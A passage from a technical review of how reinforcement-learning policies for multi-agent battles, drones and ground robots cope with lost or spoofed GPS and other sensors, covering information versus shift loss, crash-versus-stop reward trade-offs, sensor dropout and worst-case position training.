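Here *s* is the true state of the whole battle, which the simulator supplies, and another network calculates the weights θ from it. Training pushes *Q*_team at each step towards the reward just received plus *Q*_team at the next step. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Harding and colleagues, 2021) explains that this is useful if the team's value never falls when one unit's own value rises, which here means that no weight is negative. Each unit's highest-valued action is then also its part of the best joint action, so after training the units can act separately without the central network. QMIX had the highest average win rate of the methods that *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent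 Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared on Samvelyan and colleagues' battles.

Sur and colleagues train the messages, the shared picture and the policy together for 20 million steps. The training objective adds together the error in *Q*_team, the error in the decoded picture and a penalty for showing dead units as alive. Training therefore pushes the same networks both to win the battle and to depict it accurately, and improving one can worsen the other.

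### The win rates

Every unit had working GPS throughout the main training. In the tests, the simulator replaced the coordinates of jammed units with misleading zeros. Under total denial, every unit was jammed. Under partial denial, some units kept GPS: the aircraft in air-ground reconnaissance, one randomly chosen unit in the withdrawing attack, and the helicopter and scout platoons in TigerClaw. The last column gives results for the retrained comparison, a policy trained and tested under total denial. Each figure is an average over 5,000 games.

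| Scenario | With GPS | Partial denial | Total denial | Retrained without GPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-ground reconnaissance | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Withdrawing attack | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| TigerClaw | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

The teams still win most of their games without any GPS, but they lose much more often. In air-ground reconnaissance, the share of lost games rises from 3% to 32%.

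### Information loss and shift loss

The retrained score lies between the other two, or close to one of them, so it divides the total loss into two parts:

with GPS − denied = (with GPS − retrained) + (retrained − denied)

The first bracket is the information loss, the fall that remains even when a policy is trained without the signal. The second is the shift loss, the further fall caused by training the original policy only with the signal. In air-ground reconnaissance, for example, the information loss is 0.97 − 0.94 = 0.03 and the shift loss is 0.94 − 0.68 = 0.26.

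| Scenario | Total loss | Information loss | Shift loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-ground reconnaissance | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Withdrawing attack | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| TigerClaw | 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.15 |

If the results are taken at face value, retraining recovers about 90% of the loss in air-ground reconnaissance, all of it in TigerClaw, and none of it in the withdrawing attack. A designer who tested only the withdrawing attack would therefore conclude that the drones needed another sensor, although testing either of the other scenarios would have suggested different training.

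Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, divide losses in much the same way for ready-made models to be run on an existing vehicle or robot. A sensing gap comes from information that the sensors do not capture, and further training cannot close it. A distribution gap comes from conditions that differ from those in training, and more data can repair it. They also prove that removing information, such as GPS, can never improve the best possible policy, because a policy that has the information could always ignore it. Removal makes the best policy strictly worse only if every optimal policy needs what was removed.

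By that argument an information loss below zero is impossible, yet TigerClaw has one of −0.01. The theorem concerns the best possible policies, while the experiment measures policies that a training run happened to produce, and these fall short of the best by some unknown amount. If the shortfall is different with and without GPS, then

measured information loss = true information loss + (shortfall without GPS − shortfall with GPS)

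In TigerClaw the difference is tiny and could be due to chance across the 5,000 games. The equation matters much more for the withdrawing attack.

The retrained score is closer to a lower bound on performance without GPS, though Sur and colleagues call it an "upper bound". If a policy wins 70% of its games without GPS, then a win rate of at least 70% is possible, and a better-trained policy might win more.

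### The withdrawing attack without map coordinates

Several other results suggest that a much better policy exists for the withdrawing attack. In Samvelyan and colleagues' standard version of this battle, the units never receive map coordinates, and in their experiments the units received no terrain information either. QMIX still reached a win rate of 0.87. Hu and colleagues later got 0.96 from ordinary QMIX and 1.00 after tuning its settings. Yu and colleagues reached 0.997 using a shared picture that does not depend on a unit knowing its own position on the map.

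*SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) went further and trained policies that received only the time step and the unit's identity number. Because many of the standard battles begin the same way every time, such a policy can win by replaying a memorised sequence of actions. It learned something good on the withdrawing attack and on all but four of the other maps.

These versions are not identical to the one in the jamming test, and Hu and colleagues report the best score their runs reached, so the comparison is a little unfair. But if a win rate of 0.96 or more is possible without coordinates, the missing information can lower the win rate by at most 0.04. Most of the measured loss of 0.23 would then come from a failure of the retraining run.

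The shared picture may have caused that failure. Sur and colleagues noticed that the picture's error rose during training in this scenario, and they suspect that the networks became less accurate as they learned to fight. The picture isn't much use here, since plain QMIX, whose units exchange no messages, won practically every game in the same paper. Without GPS the picture is harder to produce, so learning to produce it may have taken up more of the training and left less for learning to kite. Nobody has tested this explanation, which could be done by retraining without either GPS or the picture.

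If it is right, the withdrawing attack belongs with the other two scenarios, because the original policy learned to use coordinates it didn't need and did worse when they turned to zeros. The drop looks like pure information loss in the measured split only because the retrained policy also happened to score 0.70.

### Why retraining worked elsewhere

In air-ground reconnaissance, the ground units have to travel to an enemy they can't see, so it is less obvious why a policy without GPS does so well. The messages clearly help. Plain QMIX won only 47% of these games, mostly because time ran out before the ground units found the enemy. The retrained team won 94% with messages and no GPS.

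The system can also give each unit everyone's starting positions, which would make the task far easier. It probably did not do so in the jamming test, because units with that information win 99% of their games without any messages, while the team in that test won only 33% with one round of messages.

The layout of the map is a more likely explanation. The enemy can be in only four corners, so a ground unit needs only a rough idea of its own position to head for the right one. Yu and colleagues' results support this. Their policies won 98% of games with the usual corner starts but only 69% when the aircraft and the enemy could start together anywhere on the map. Those policies had trained on corner starts, so some of the drop comes from the unfamiliar layout. Still, retraining without GPS would probably recover less on a map where the enemy could be anywhere.

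TigerClaw seems to need GPS even less. Plain QMIX had a win rate of 0.88 there without any messages, the same as the shared-picture system after retraining without GPS. The friendly units see 30 pixels in every direction and the enemy follows fixed rules, so a unit can apparently choose a good action from what it sees around it. The original policy's win rate still fell by 0.14 when its coordinates were replaced with zeros. A policy can evidently come to depend on an input the task doesn't require because that input was always present in training.

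### When some units keep GPS

Sur and colleagues conclude that in all three scenarios their method can reduce the damage from losing GPS even if only one unit still has it. Their figures contradict this for air-ground reconnaissance, where the win rate is 0.68 whether or not the aircraft keeps its signal.

This is probably because the ground units, which had lost GPS, needed it most. The aircraft starts beside the enemy and can report the enemy's exact map position, but a ground unit that doesn't know its own position can't turn that report into a direction. Locating the aircraft more accurately therefore did not help the ground units. If one of them had kept GPS instead of the aircraft, it could have found the enemy, but the other nine would still have had to join it before the attack could succeed.

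In the withdrawing attack, the win rate rose from 0.70 to 0.83 when one of the three units had GPS. In TigerClaw, leaving GPS on the helicopter and the scouts raised it from 0.73 to 0.85, almost as high as with GPS on every unit. These are large improvements, and the second would be encouraging for an army that can afford jam-resistant receivers for only a few vehicles.

But it isn't clear that messages produced the improvement. The unit with GPS may have helped its teammates locate themselves, which is the paper's explanation, or it may have fought better itself because its own observation contained no misleading zeros. Either would raise the win rate. Repeating the partial-denial test with messages switched off could separate the two explanations. Yu and colleagues switched off all messages in a related test, with GPS left as it was, and the win rate fell by about 20% in one altered version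 of the withdrawing attack. Sur and colleagues report no such test under GPS denial.

They also point out that in the withdrawing attack their method does as well without retraining as with it. This is true only in that scenario, where the retrained policy was itself weak. In the other two, retraining adds 0.26 and 0.15 to the win rate.

### Games, training runs and missing comparisons

With 5,000 games per figure, luck in individual games matters little. A win rate of 0.70 has a standard error of

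√(0.7 × 0.3 / 5,000) ≈ 0.006

so another 5,000 games with the same policy would usually give a result within about 0.01. Training is a larger source of uncertainty. It starts from random weights and explores at random, so two runs with identical settings can produce policies of different quality, and playing more games with one of them says nothing about the other. Samvelyan and colleagues used five independent runs for each experiment for this reason. The jamming table gives one number per condition and no spread between runs.

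Other tables in the same paper give a rough idea of how large the spread might be. For the withdrawing attack with GPS, the shared-picture system scores 1.00 in two tests, 0.98 with a single message round and 0.93 in the jamming test. Different settings probably explain some of that 0.07 range, but it is more than twice the 0.03 information loss in air-ground reconnaissance, so that loss could easily be zero or 0.10.

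The total loss is more certain than its split into information loss and shift loss. The total compares test scores with and without the signal for policies trained in the same way, while the split depends on a separate training run. If that run had scored 0.05 higher, the information loss would be 0.05 smaller and the shift loss 0.05 larger. An error of that size would still leave most of the large shift losses of 0.26 and 0.15.

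The jamming table also contains only one method. According to the abstract, the shared picture makes the policies resilient to GPS denial, but without results for plain QMIX or another system under the same denial, readers can't tell whether the picture reduced the effect of the denial or made it worse. The paper does compare systems in a test with shorter sight ranges, with mixed results. With a sight range of 10 pixels in TigerClaw, the shared-picture system won 64% of its games and plain QMIX won 43%, but a simple system in which units sent each other their raw observations won 65%.

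That test also shows how much the units rely on what they can see directly, which the jamming did not affect. When the sight range in the withdrawing attack fell from 9 pixels to 3, every method lost every game. A real drone whose cameras or radio ranging also worked badly could do far worse than the results in the table, and a retrained policy would have less other information to rely on.

Losing GPS is also easier to cope with in StarCraft II than in the real world, because units move by fixed distances in four directions and don't drift with the wind or misjudge their own speed. Ellis and colleagues found that little of the hidden information in the standard battles matters, because units see far enough to share most of the relevant facts. Their criticism applies most directly to the withdrawing attack, since the other two scenarios vary the starting positions. The exact percentages are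 therefore a poor guide to real drones. The finding that a policy can rely on a signal it doesn't need seems more likely to carry over, because it depends much more on how training works than on the details of the game.

### Later comparisons

No later study appears to have repeated the three-way comparison for satellite navigation. Zongo and colleagues compare a policy trained on clean GPS positions with one trained on corrupted positions, but include none trained without GPS. Their results can show that training on corrupted positions recovers some of the lost performance, but not how much loss would remain with the best training. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) studies protections that work during flight and can complement or replace such training.

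Huang and colleagues retrained driving models that had lost part of their camera's view. Retraining made up for a moderate loss if it also adjusted the part of the network that processes images, but it did not fully make up for a severe loss. If retraining can change only some parts of the network, a model that just needs practice with the reduced view could therefore appear to lack the information it needs to drive.

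The closest parallel comes from robot arms. Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026), in *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, trained simulated arms to pick up a cube by imitating demonstrations. Some policies received ordinary colour images and some also received depth images. The policy that never had depth plays the part of the retrained comparison. The study covered three image-processing networks, with eight training runs for each condition:

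| Image network | With depth | Never had depth | Trained with depth, then blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 57.8% | 47.9% | 17.4% |
| DINOv2 | 86.1% | 76.2% | 51.3% |
| MoGe-2 | 79.0% | 69.0% | 27.2% |

The information loss is about 10 percentage points for every network, while the shift loss ranges from 25 to 42 points. As in two of the StarCraft II scenarios, most of the loss comes from the policy's lack of training without the sensor. All three policies would have done better in the tests without a depth camera if they had also been trained without one.

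Rasool and colleagues treat each training run as one data point, rather than counting its 200 test episodes as independent evidence. Their intervals are wide. For ResNet-18, the average difference between complete depth images and images with gaps was 11.2 points, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 19.8. If the StarCraft II runs varied anywhere near as much, a single run per condition could not measure an information loss of 3 points.

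Rasool and colleagues also found that the shift loss depends on what replaces the missing data. The blanked image in the table above gave every pixel the same distance and marked it as valid, which no policy had encountered in training. When they instead substituted a depth image from a different scene, which was wrong but looked normal, ResNet-18 lost only 8 points. That left it slightly better than the policy that never had depth, so its shift loss disappeared. For DINOv2 and MoGe-2, the shift loss fell to about 20 and 23 points. The shift losses of 0.26 and 0.15 in StarCraft II likewise apply only to coordinates of zero. The same policies might lose more or less if they received the last good position or a drifting inertial estimate.

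## Stopping or pressing on where a sensor is denied

The win rate in Sur and colleagues' jamming test doesn't show how the units failed. In a lost game, they could have wandered off, stood still or attacked at the wrong moment. The difference hardly matters in a game, but it matters with a real vehicle. If the vehicle stops when it loses a sensor, it fails at its task; if it keeps driving without it, it may also hit somebody.

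Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues at Cranfield University (2024) trained a simulated wheeled robot to cross a maze where its sensors fail in certain places. Their benchmark, *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, shows how much the two kinds of failure can differ.

### A maze with blind zones

The maze measures 10 metres by 10 and contains fixed obstacles. The robot has ten seconds, divided into 50 equal steps, to reach its goal, and a collision ends the run. Some policies receive 20 distances across a 180-degree arc from lidar, a laser range-finder, along with the exact distance and direction to the goal. Others receive only a colour camera image, in which a pink sphere half a metre wide marks the goal.

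At the start of each run, the simulator places a square zone somewhere in the maze. Its sides are 3, 5 or 7 metres long, so it covers up to 9%, 25% or 49% of the floor. Inside a lidar zone, every distance reading has a random error of up to about 5 metres. Inside a camera zone, the whole image turns black. The team compared four learning algorithms. PPO and TD3 are both widely used, PPO-LSTM adds a memory to PPO, and DreamerV3 learns a model of its surroundings to predict what will happen next.

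The benchmark is only an analogue of satellite denial, because the robot's position stayed accurate throughout. A lidar robot in a noise zone had the exact direction to its goal but no reliable distances to the walls. A jammed drone often has the opposite problem. The camera tests are a little closer to jamming, because the image is the policy's only information about where the goal is.

### Time-outs that turn into crashes

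Wisniewski and colleagues plotted 100 runs on each of two maps for two PPO policies, one trained on clean maps and the other on maps with 3-metre noise zones.

| Training maps | Test map | Reached goal | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| Clean | 7-metre noise zone | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| 3-metre noise zones | Clean | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| 3-metre noise zones | 7-metre noise zone | 49 | 51 | 0 |

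Noise training nearly doubled the successes in the largest zone, from 26 to 49, but more than doubled the crashes, from 24 to 51. The clean-trained policy tended to stop inside the zone until time ran out, whereas the noise-trained policy kept driving.

The noise-trained policy doesn't seem to have become any better at avoiding walls it couldn't measure. Of the clean-trained policy's 50 runs that ended before the time limit, 26 reached the goal and 24 crashed. Of the noise-trained policy's 100, 49 reached the goal and 51 crashed. In effect, 50 time-outs became 23 extra successes and 27 extra crashes, which is close to an even split. The comparison is rough, since the runs that timed out may have been the harder ones.

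The driving was also riskier on maps without noise. Successes there fell from 79 to 69, and the ten runs that no longer succeeded all ended in crashes.

A hundred runs is a small sample. Over five batches of 100, the clean-trained policy averaged 35.2% in the largest zone and the noise-trained one 54.0%, so the true gain is probably nearer 19 points than 23. The paper gives no such averages for crashes. Noise training began to help only when the test zone was 5 metres wide, and in smaller zones the clean-trained PPO policy did at least as well.

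Training with lidar noise lowered TD3's success rate on every map. Without that noise in training, it succeeded in 87.2% of runs on clean maps and 51.4% in the largest zone, where it was within three points of noise-trained PPO. The choice of algorithm therefore mattered almost as much as the choice of training data. It is unclear whether TD3 also crashed less, because the paper sorts only PPO's failures into crashes and time-outs.

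### Driving in circles with a black camera

For one set of camera tests, the team removed the obstacles and put a 3-metre blackout zone around a goal in the centre of the map. PPO trained on clean maps succeeded in all 100 runs without the zone but in only 5 with it. The robot drove up to the zone, lost its image and stopped.

The PPO policy that had trained with blackouts succeeded 75 times. It had no better way of locating the goal. It drove in circles inside the zone and often found the goal by chance. This works on a map without obstacles, but the policy had learned to drive blind in the ordinary maze, where it could crash.

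The other algorithms also nearly always failed in the zone after clean training. After blackout training, they succeeded between 66 and 87 times out of 100, and DreamerV3 did best. PPO policies trained on more severe blackouts, with 5-metre or 7-metre zones, failed even when the camera worked throughout.

Blackout training helped much less when the obstacles were restored and the 3-metre zone was placed at random. DreamerV3 improved from 73.2% to 80.6% and TD3 from 68.4% to 73.2%, while PPO-LSTM did not improve. Some of the difference comes from the zone no longer always surrounding the goal, but blind circling is also a much worse strategy among obstacles.

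### Why driving blind paid

The reward function explains much of this behaviour. The robot receives +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision and −1/50 for every other step. Wisniewski and colleagues added the small penalty per step to keep the robot from learning to stand still. As a side effect, stopping in a noise zone became as bad as crashing, because a robot that stands still for all 50 steps scores 50 × (−1/50) = −1. Even a slim chance of reaching the goal therefore made it worth driving on.

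Suppose a blind robot that drives on reaches the goal with probability *p* and otherwise crashes. Let a crash cost *C* and a time-out cost *T*, and ignore the charge per step in runs that end early. Driving on earns more on average if

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *C* > −*T*

which is the same as

*p* > (*C* − *T*) / (*C* + 1)

When *C* and *T* are both 1, the threshold is zero. A robot with an even chance of success then expects 0 from driving on and −1 from stopping. If the crash penalty *C* rises to 5 and the time-out penalty *T* stays at 1, the threshold rises to two-thirds. The same robot now expects 0.5 − 2.5 = −2 from driving on and still −1 from stopping, so it should stop.

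The formula can also be applied to the actual runs in the largest lidar zone. With a time-out cost of 1, the clean-trained policy's 100 runs are worth 26 − 24*C* − 50 points in total, and the noise-trained policy's are worth 49 − 51*C*:

| Cost of a crash | Clean-trained total | Noise-trained total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −48 | −2 |
| 2.7 | −89 | −89 |
| 5 | −144 | −206 |

The noise-trained policy is better only if the penalty for a crash is less than about 2.7 times the penalty for a time-out. Including the per-step penalty lowers that figure to about 1.8, assuming the runs that finished early took half the allowed time on average. This calculation only rescores existing runs. A policy trained with a higher crash penalty might behave differently from both policies, but the team did not train one.

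The reward doesn't explain why the clean-trained policy stopped, because that policy had learned from the same reward. Wisniewski and colleagues think it stopped because the noisy readings were unlike anything in its training. If so, it stopped by accident, and a designer could not count on the same behavior with a different network or fault.

### Rewards and scores that favour a crash

Other driving research has the same problem. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked published reward functions for self-driving cars. Seven of the nine they could score gave a car more reward for crashing halfway to its destination than for staying parked. They also calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same reward, which is another form of the break-even point in the example. Under all nine functions, a car that crashed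 as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver would still earn more by driving. One of the nine came from a racing game, where crashes matter less.

A newer example is *RVN-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that navigate by camera. Its standard reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −0.01 for each step without progress, and −0.1 for a collision, which ends the run. A robot that stands still for more than ten steps therefore loses more reward than one that crashes immediately. The benchmark also supplies a separate collision cost of 1, but only for training methods that can use it.

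*Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a robot for moving, to discourage freezing, but gives no reward for steps in which lidar data are missing. The robot therefore gets no bonus for moving without lidar, but it may also avoid the penalty if it crashes.

Scores for comparing finished policies can differ just as much. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) gives every failed run −1, whether it ended in a collision or a time-out. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) does not count a time-out as a failure. In Cranfield's largest lidar zone, the clean-trained policy would have 74 failures under the first rule and the noise-trained policy 51. Under the second, they would have 24 and 51, so the ranking reverses.

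How much a policy explores also depends on whether a crash ends the run. In *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026), one policy explored an average of 20.38 sectors when robots could recover from collisions, but 11.48 when the first collision stopped them permanently. A more cautious policy that kept away from fixed objects explored 13.61 under the stricter rule.

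### The limits of a larger crash penalty

Raising the crash penalty very high can lead a policy to do nothing. *Trajectory First* (2025) greatly increased the collision penalty in a task where a simulated robot had to press a button, and an existing training method produced policies that never touched the button. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

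A larger collision penalty also does not reward keeping a safe distance, because a near miss is not penalised. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars it could not sense. Multiplying the collision penalty by 25 or 50 produced a safety margin in only one or two of ten training runs. Adding a penalty for coming within 8 centimetres of a pillar worked much better, raising the average clearance from about 10 to 48 millimetres. When Hao increased the pillars' radius from 30 to 55 millimetres, the arm still reached its goal without contact in 89% of runs, compared with about 10% without the added penalty.

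The arm could learn to avoid pillars it couldn't sense because they stood in almost the same place every time, but a blind policy in an unfamiliar area has no such regularity to learn. The maze that Wisniewski and colleagues adapted came with a similar penalty for driving within a metre of a wall, which they removed so that the policy would learn avoidance without that help. Restoring it might have made the noise-trained policy more careful where its lidar worked, though probably not inside a zone.

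### Recording what the robot does

Several recent studies report enough to reveal this kind of trade. *ScanDreamer* (2026) lists successes, collisions and time-outs separately for a simulated quadrotor. *RefineFly* (2026), which trains drones to follow instructions, distinguishes drones that get stuck from those that land in the wrong place. Neither study tested its drones with a sensor removed.

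A navigation run can count as a success even if the robot hits something on the way. In *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), the agent with the highest success rate also had the highest rate of these "dirty" successes. The measured rate depends heavily on how a collision is defined. For one agent, it was 41.7% with the simulator's own collision signal and 6.4% with a cruder substitute.

The fullest evidence of how a system behaves during a sensor fault comes from robot arms. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested two large models, π0.5 and GR00T, that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The researchers blacked out one camera or froze its image, and measured what the arm touched, moved and dropped. When the wrist camera failed from the start, π0.5 succeeded in 21.3% of runs with a black image and in none with a frozen one. The physical effects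 differed much more. The arm disturbed other objects in 5.3% of runs with a black image and 42.7% with a frozen one. It pushed with a sustained force of more than 100 newtons in 36% of runs with a frozen image and in none with a black one.

The arm tended to move less when given a black image, but a frozen image looked normal, so the arm kept moving in response to an outdated scene. A drone with a frozen position input flies past its goal for the same reason.

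Suh and colleagues also tried two remedies. One replaces the model's internal representation of the faulty image with an average from normal images. When the scene camera's image was black, this raised π0.5's success rate from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the arm also disturbed other objects in 13.3% of runs, up from 6.7%. The model may have treated the average as a real view and moved more freely.

The other remedy, training with black images, sometimes both raised success and reduced disturbance. With a frozen scene camera, it raised success from 2.7% to 53.0% and cut disturbance from 25.3% to 6.0%. In another condition, it increased unwanted contact. A higher success rate under a fault therefore often, but not always, comes with more physical risk.

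### When stopping is the dangerous choice

The right penalties depend on the vehicle. A small robot that bumps into a wall at walking pace may lose little more than one that stops, but a heavy truck can kill someone. If the penalty for a crash is 100 times the penalty for a time-out, and success is still worth 1, then by the formula the truck should drive on only if it has at least a 98% chance of success. Speed matters too, and *How to Brake?* (2025) uses a crash penalty that grows with the vehicles' relative speed. Such a penalty would at least encourage a policy to move slowly when it has to move blind.

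An armed vehicle that keeps driving after a sensor is denied may also carry its weapons somewhere nobody intended. Wisniewski and colleagues call the risky behaviour of their noise-trained policies unacceptable where safety is critical, and that objection is stronger for an armed vehicle. But stopping the vehicle and disabling its weapons are separate decisions. A controller could hold fire as soon as the vehicle's position becomes doubtful and still move it out of the way.

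Stopping is sometimes unsafe. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air. A quadrotor can hover, but without a position fix it may drift with the wind, and its battery keeps draining. On the ground, the US Army training text *Ambush* tells drivers caught on a stretch of road under attack to drive out as fast as possible.

Ukraine's ground robots face similar risks, although the reported cases don't involve satellite navigation. The German broadcaster DW describes a supply robot that stopped halfway because an enemy drone was in sight. About an hour later it came under attack and its cargo caught fire. According to Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware*, a robot that loses its control link either stops or moves uncontrolled, and is vulnerable either way. Moving can also expose a robot to attack. Small Wars Journal (2025) reports that units avoid using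 ground robots in daylight because their movement is easy to spot.

Suppose a vehicle scores +1 for getting through and −5 for crashing, while stopping scores −1 on a quiet road and −4 under fire. It should drive on if its chance of success is above 67% on the quiet road or above 17% under fire. If the chance is 50%, it should stop on the quiet road and keep going under fire. Training with one fixed time-out penalty cannot produce both choices. The policy also needs inputs that distinguish the two situations and some indication that its sensor has failed.

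A controller often has better options than stopping or pressing on. The Cranfield robot usually enters a zone from a place where its sensors worked, so it could back out the way it came. Wisniewski and colleagues suggest a two-level controller whose upper level could change the immediate goal from reaching the target to getting out of the noise.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) develops a related idea for walking robots, which can fall over if they freeze mid-stride. After a stop command, the system estimates whether a learned stopping policy can safely halt the robot from its current state, then selects either that policy or one for falling. The estimate doesn't depend on the policy that was performing the task, so a reward that favours pressing on would not bias it. A jammed vehicle would have to make the same kind of estimate with its remaining sensors.

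## Training policies for a missing or false position

Retraining without GPS recovered most of the lost win rate in two of the StarCraft II battles. Training with noise in the Cranfield maze increased both crashes and successes. In both studies, the researchers added the fault to the simulator and then trained the policy as usual. Other methods control more closely which inputs the policy loses in training, how false the remaining inputs are, and what the policy can use instead.

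### Sensor dropout

Dropout is a standard training method that switches off a random selection of a neural network's internal units at each training step, to keep the network from depending too much on any one of them. Liu, Siravuru and colleagues applied the idea to whole sensors in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017) and called it sensor dropout.

Their policy drove a car in a racing simulator using three groups of inputs. Ten numbers stood in for odometry and GPS, including the car's velocity and its position relative to the centre of the track. The other two groups were 19 laser distances and a small colour image.

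During training, the algorithm keeps picking which sensors stay on. Three sensors allow eight combinations. The algorithm excludes the one with everything off and picks among the other seven with equal probability, so the position group is missing 3/7 of the time, or about 43%. It sets the missing sensor's features to zero and multiplies the remaining ones by

α = number of features in total / number of features still on

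so that the later layers receive inputs of roughly the usual size. The camera supplied 87.9% of the features, so switching it off multiplies the others by about 8.

Liu and colleagues also penalised the network for choosing different actions from different combinations of sensors. At any moment it can produce seven actions, one for each combination, and the penalty pulls them all towards the action from the combination with the highest expected reward. Without the penalty, the car could jerk when a sensor cuts out. With one of the two learning algorithms they tried, the variance in steering across combinations was 0.118 without dropout, 0.082 with dropout, and 0.014 with both dropout and the penalty.

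When the team added noise to the sensors, the dropout policy's score fell by 9.8%, while the score of a system with a learned switch between three single-sensor policies fell by 51.7%. The comparison is a little unfair because the two systems differ in more than dropout. But a single network trained without dropout also did badly when it lost the camera, whereas the car trained with dropout could still drive with both camera and laser off. Dropout slightly lowered the final score in training.

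Sensor dropout assumes that the remaining sensors provide enough information for the task. It also assumes that the software can identify the failed sensor, since in the failure tests the software blanked that sensor and rescaled the others. The second assumption is reasonable for jamming, but under spoofing nothing would prompt the software to blank the receiver.

### Dropping the dominant sensor

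Random dropout does not account for which input the policy relies on most. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) measured this reliance and removed the dominant input more often. They trained a real two-armed robot to imitate 100 human demonstrations of each task. The robot received camera images, a written instruction and readings of its motor currents, which show when an arm is pressing on something.

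The network combines these inputs through attention. The share *p* of the attention that goes to the images is the measure of dependence on vision, and likewise for the other two inputs. At each training step the algorithm

1. takes the input that had the largest share at the previous step and blanks it in a random fraction of the training examples,
2. runs the network and calculates the new shares,
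3. adjusts the weights to reduce the imitation error minus λ · *H*, where *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*.

*H* is largest when each input gets a third of the attention, so the last term rewards an even spread, but its weight λ was only 0.001. The blanked fraction rose to 60% early in training and fell back to zero over the last fifth.

The team tried six tasks, such as standing up a bottle and closing a zipper, five times each. In the vision-loss test, each short batch of planned movements had a 10% chance of being computed without any camera image.

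| Training | All inputs working | Intermittent vision loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Targeted dropout | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Random dropout | 4 of 30 | not tested |

The drop from 14 to 2 is far too large to be chance, and targeted dropout clearly prevented most of it. The results for single tasks are much less certain. Unplugging a cable went from 3 successes to 5 when vision became unreliable, which must be luck. With working cameras, the ordinary policy closed the zipper three times out of five and the targeted one never did, possibly because gripping a small tab relies more on vision.

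The reason random dropout failed is less clear. Shikada and colleagues trained that policy without the reward for even attention, and it still gave 95% of its attention to vision at the end of training, compared with 37% under targeted dropout. But in the targeted run, attention had already evened out to about its final shares before any dropout began. The reward for even attention may therefore account for much of the difference between the two policies, and only a run that combined it with random dropout could show how much the targeting added.

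The study's vision loss was mild, since nine batches in ten had normal images. A jammed drone may have no position for the whole flight, but the study did not test a lasting loss. Attention might also be a poor guide to an input's importance on a drone, where two coordinates could determine the heading while getting much less attention than a large image.

### Training against a worst-case position

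Dropout prepares a policy for a missing position, while Zongo and colleagues trained theirs to handle false ones. Their simulated delivery drones follow two fixed routes, each about 10 kilometres long, which cross once and later merge. The policy controls only a drone's speed. Each second it can lower the speed by 2.57 metres a second, raise it by the same amount or leave it unchanged, and it must keep the drone at least 100 metres from the others.

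At each step, a false traffic picture replaces the true one, *S*, with probability *R*. The false picture can differ from the true one by up to 60 metres in each horizontal coordinate, 2 metres a second in speed and 5 degrees in heading. The reward always depends on the true positions, because they determine whether a collision occurs.

Searching for the worst false picture at every step would be slow, so the method uses a shortcut. A second network, the critic, estimates the future reward *V*(*S*). If each number in the picture shifts by a small amount δᵢ, then

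*V*(*S* + δ) ≈ *V*(*S*) + Σ *gᵢ* · δᵢ

where *gᵢ* is the slope of *V* in the *i*-th number. Each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −κᵢ and κᵢ, the limits above, and the terms in the sum don't affect one another. The lowest total therefore comes from pushing every number to its limit against its slope:

δᵢ = −κᵢ · sign(*gᵢ*)

Suppose *V* rises by 0.004 for each metre a neighbour's position moves east and falls by 0.001 for each metre it moves north. The method shifts the neighbour 60 metres west and 60 metres north, which lowers *V* by 60 × 0.004 + 60 × 0.001 = 0.30. One gradient calculation gives the shifts for every position in the picture.

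Zongo and colleagues prove that the error in this shortcut shrinks with the square of the size of the shift, as long as the slopes change smoothly. This offers limited reassurance because a shift of 60 metres is large compared with the 100-metre safety distance, where the reward jumps. The slopes of their network also change abruptly in places, and they give a weaker bound for that case.

The critic rates the false picture as if it were true, so the "worst" shift tends to make the traffic look more dangerous than it is. A spoofer trying to cause a collision would probably make a neighbour appear further away instead.

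Training has two phases. The first produces an ordinary policy π₀ and its critic from true observations, and the algorithm then freezes both. The second trains a new policy π with *R* between 0 and 0.5, using the frozen critic to calculate the shifts. Two penalties keep this second phase under control:

invariance = KL( π(· | *S*) ‖ π(· | *S* + δ) )

anchoring = KL( π₀(· | *S*) ‖ π(· | *S*) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. If a drone slows down, holds its speed or speeds up with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on the true picture, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 on the false one, the divergence is about 0.09. The invariance penalty encourages the policy to act similarly on both pictures. The anchoring penalty keeps its behaviour on true pictures close to that of the ordinary policy.

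### The bound on lost value

The invariance penalty also limits how much reward a false observation can cost. Let *Q*(*S*, *a*) be the expected total reward after action *a* in the true situation *S*, and let *Q*_max be the largest size it can have. A false picture changes only the probabilities of the three actions, from *p* to *q*, so the expected loss from one decision is at most *Q*_max · Σ|*p* − *q*|. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that Σ|*p* − *q*| is never more than √(2 · KL). If the average divergence is at most *B*, then

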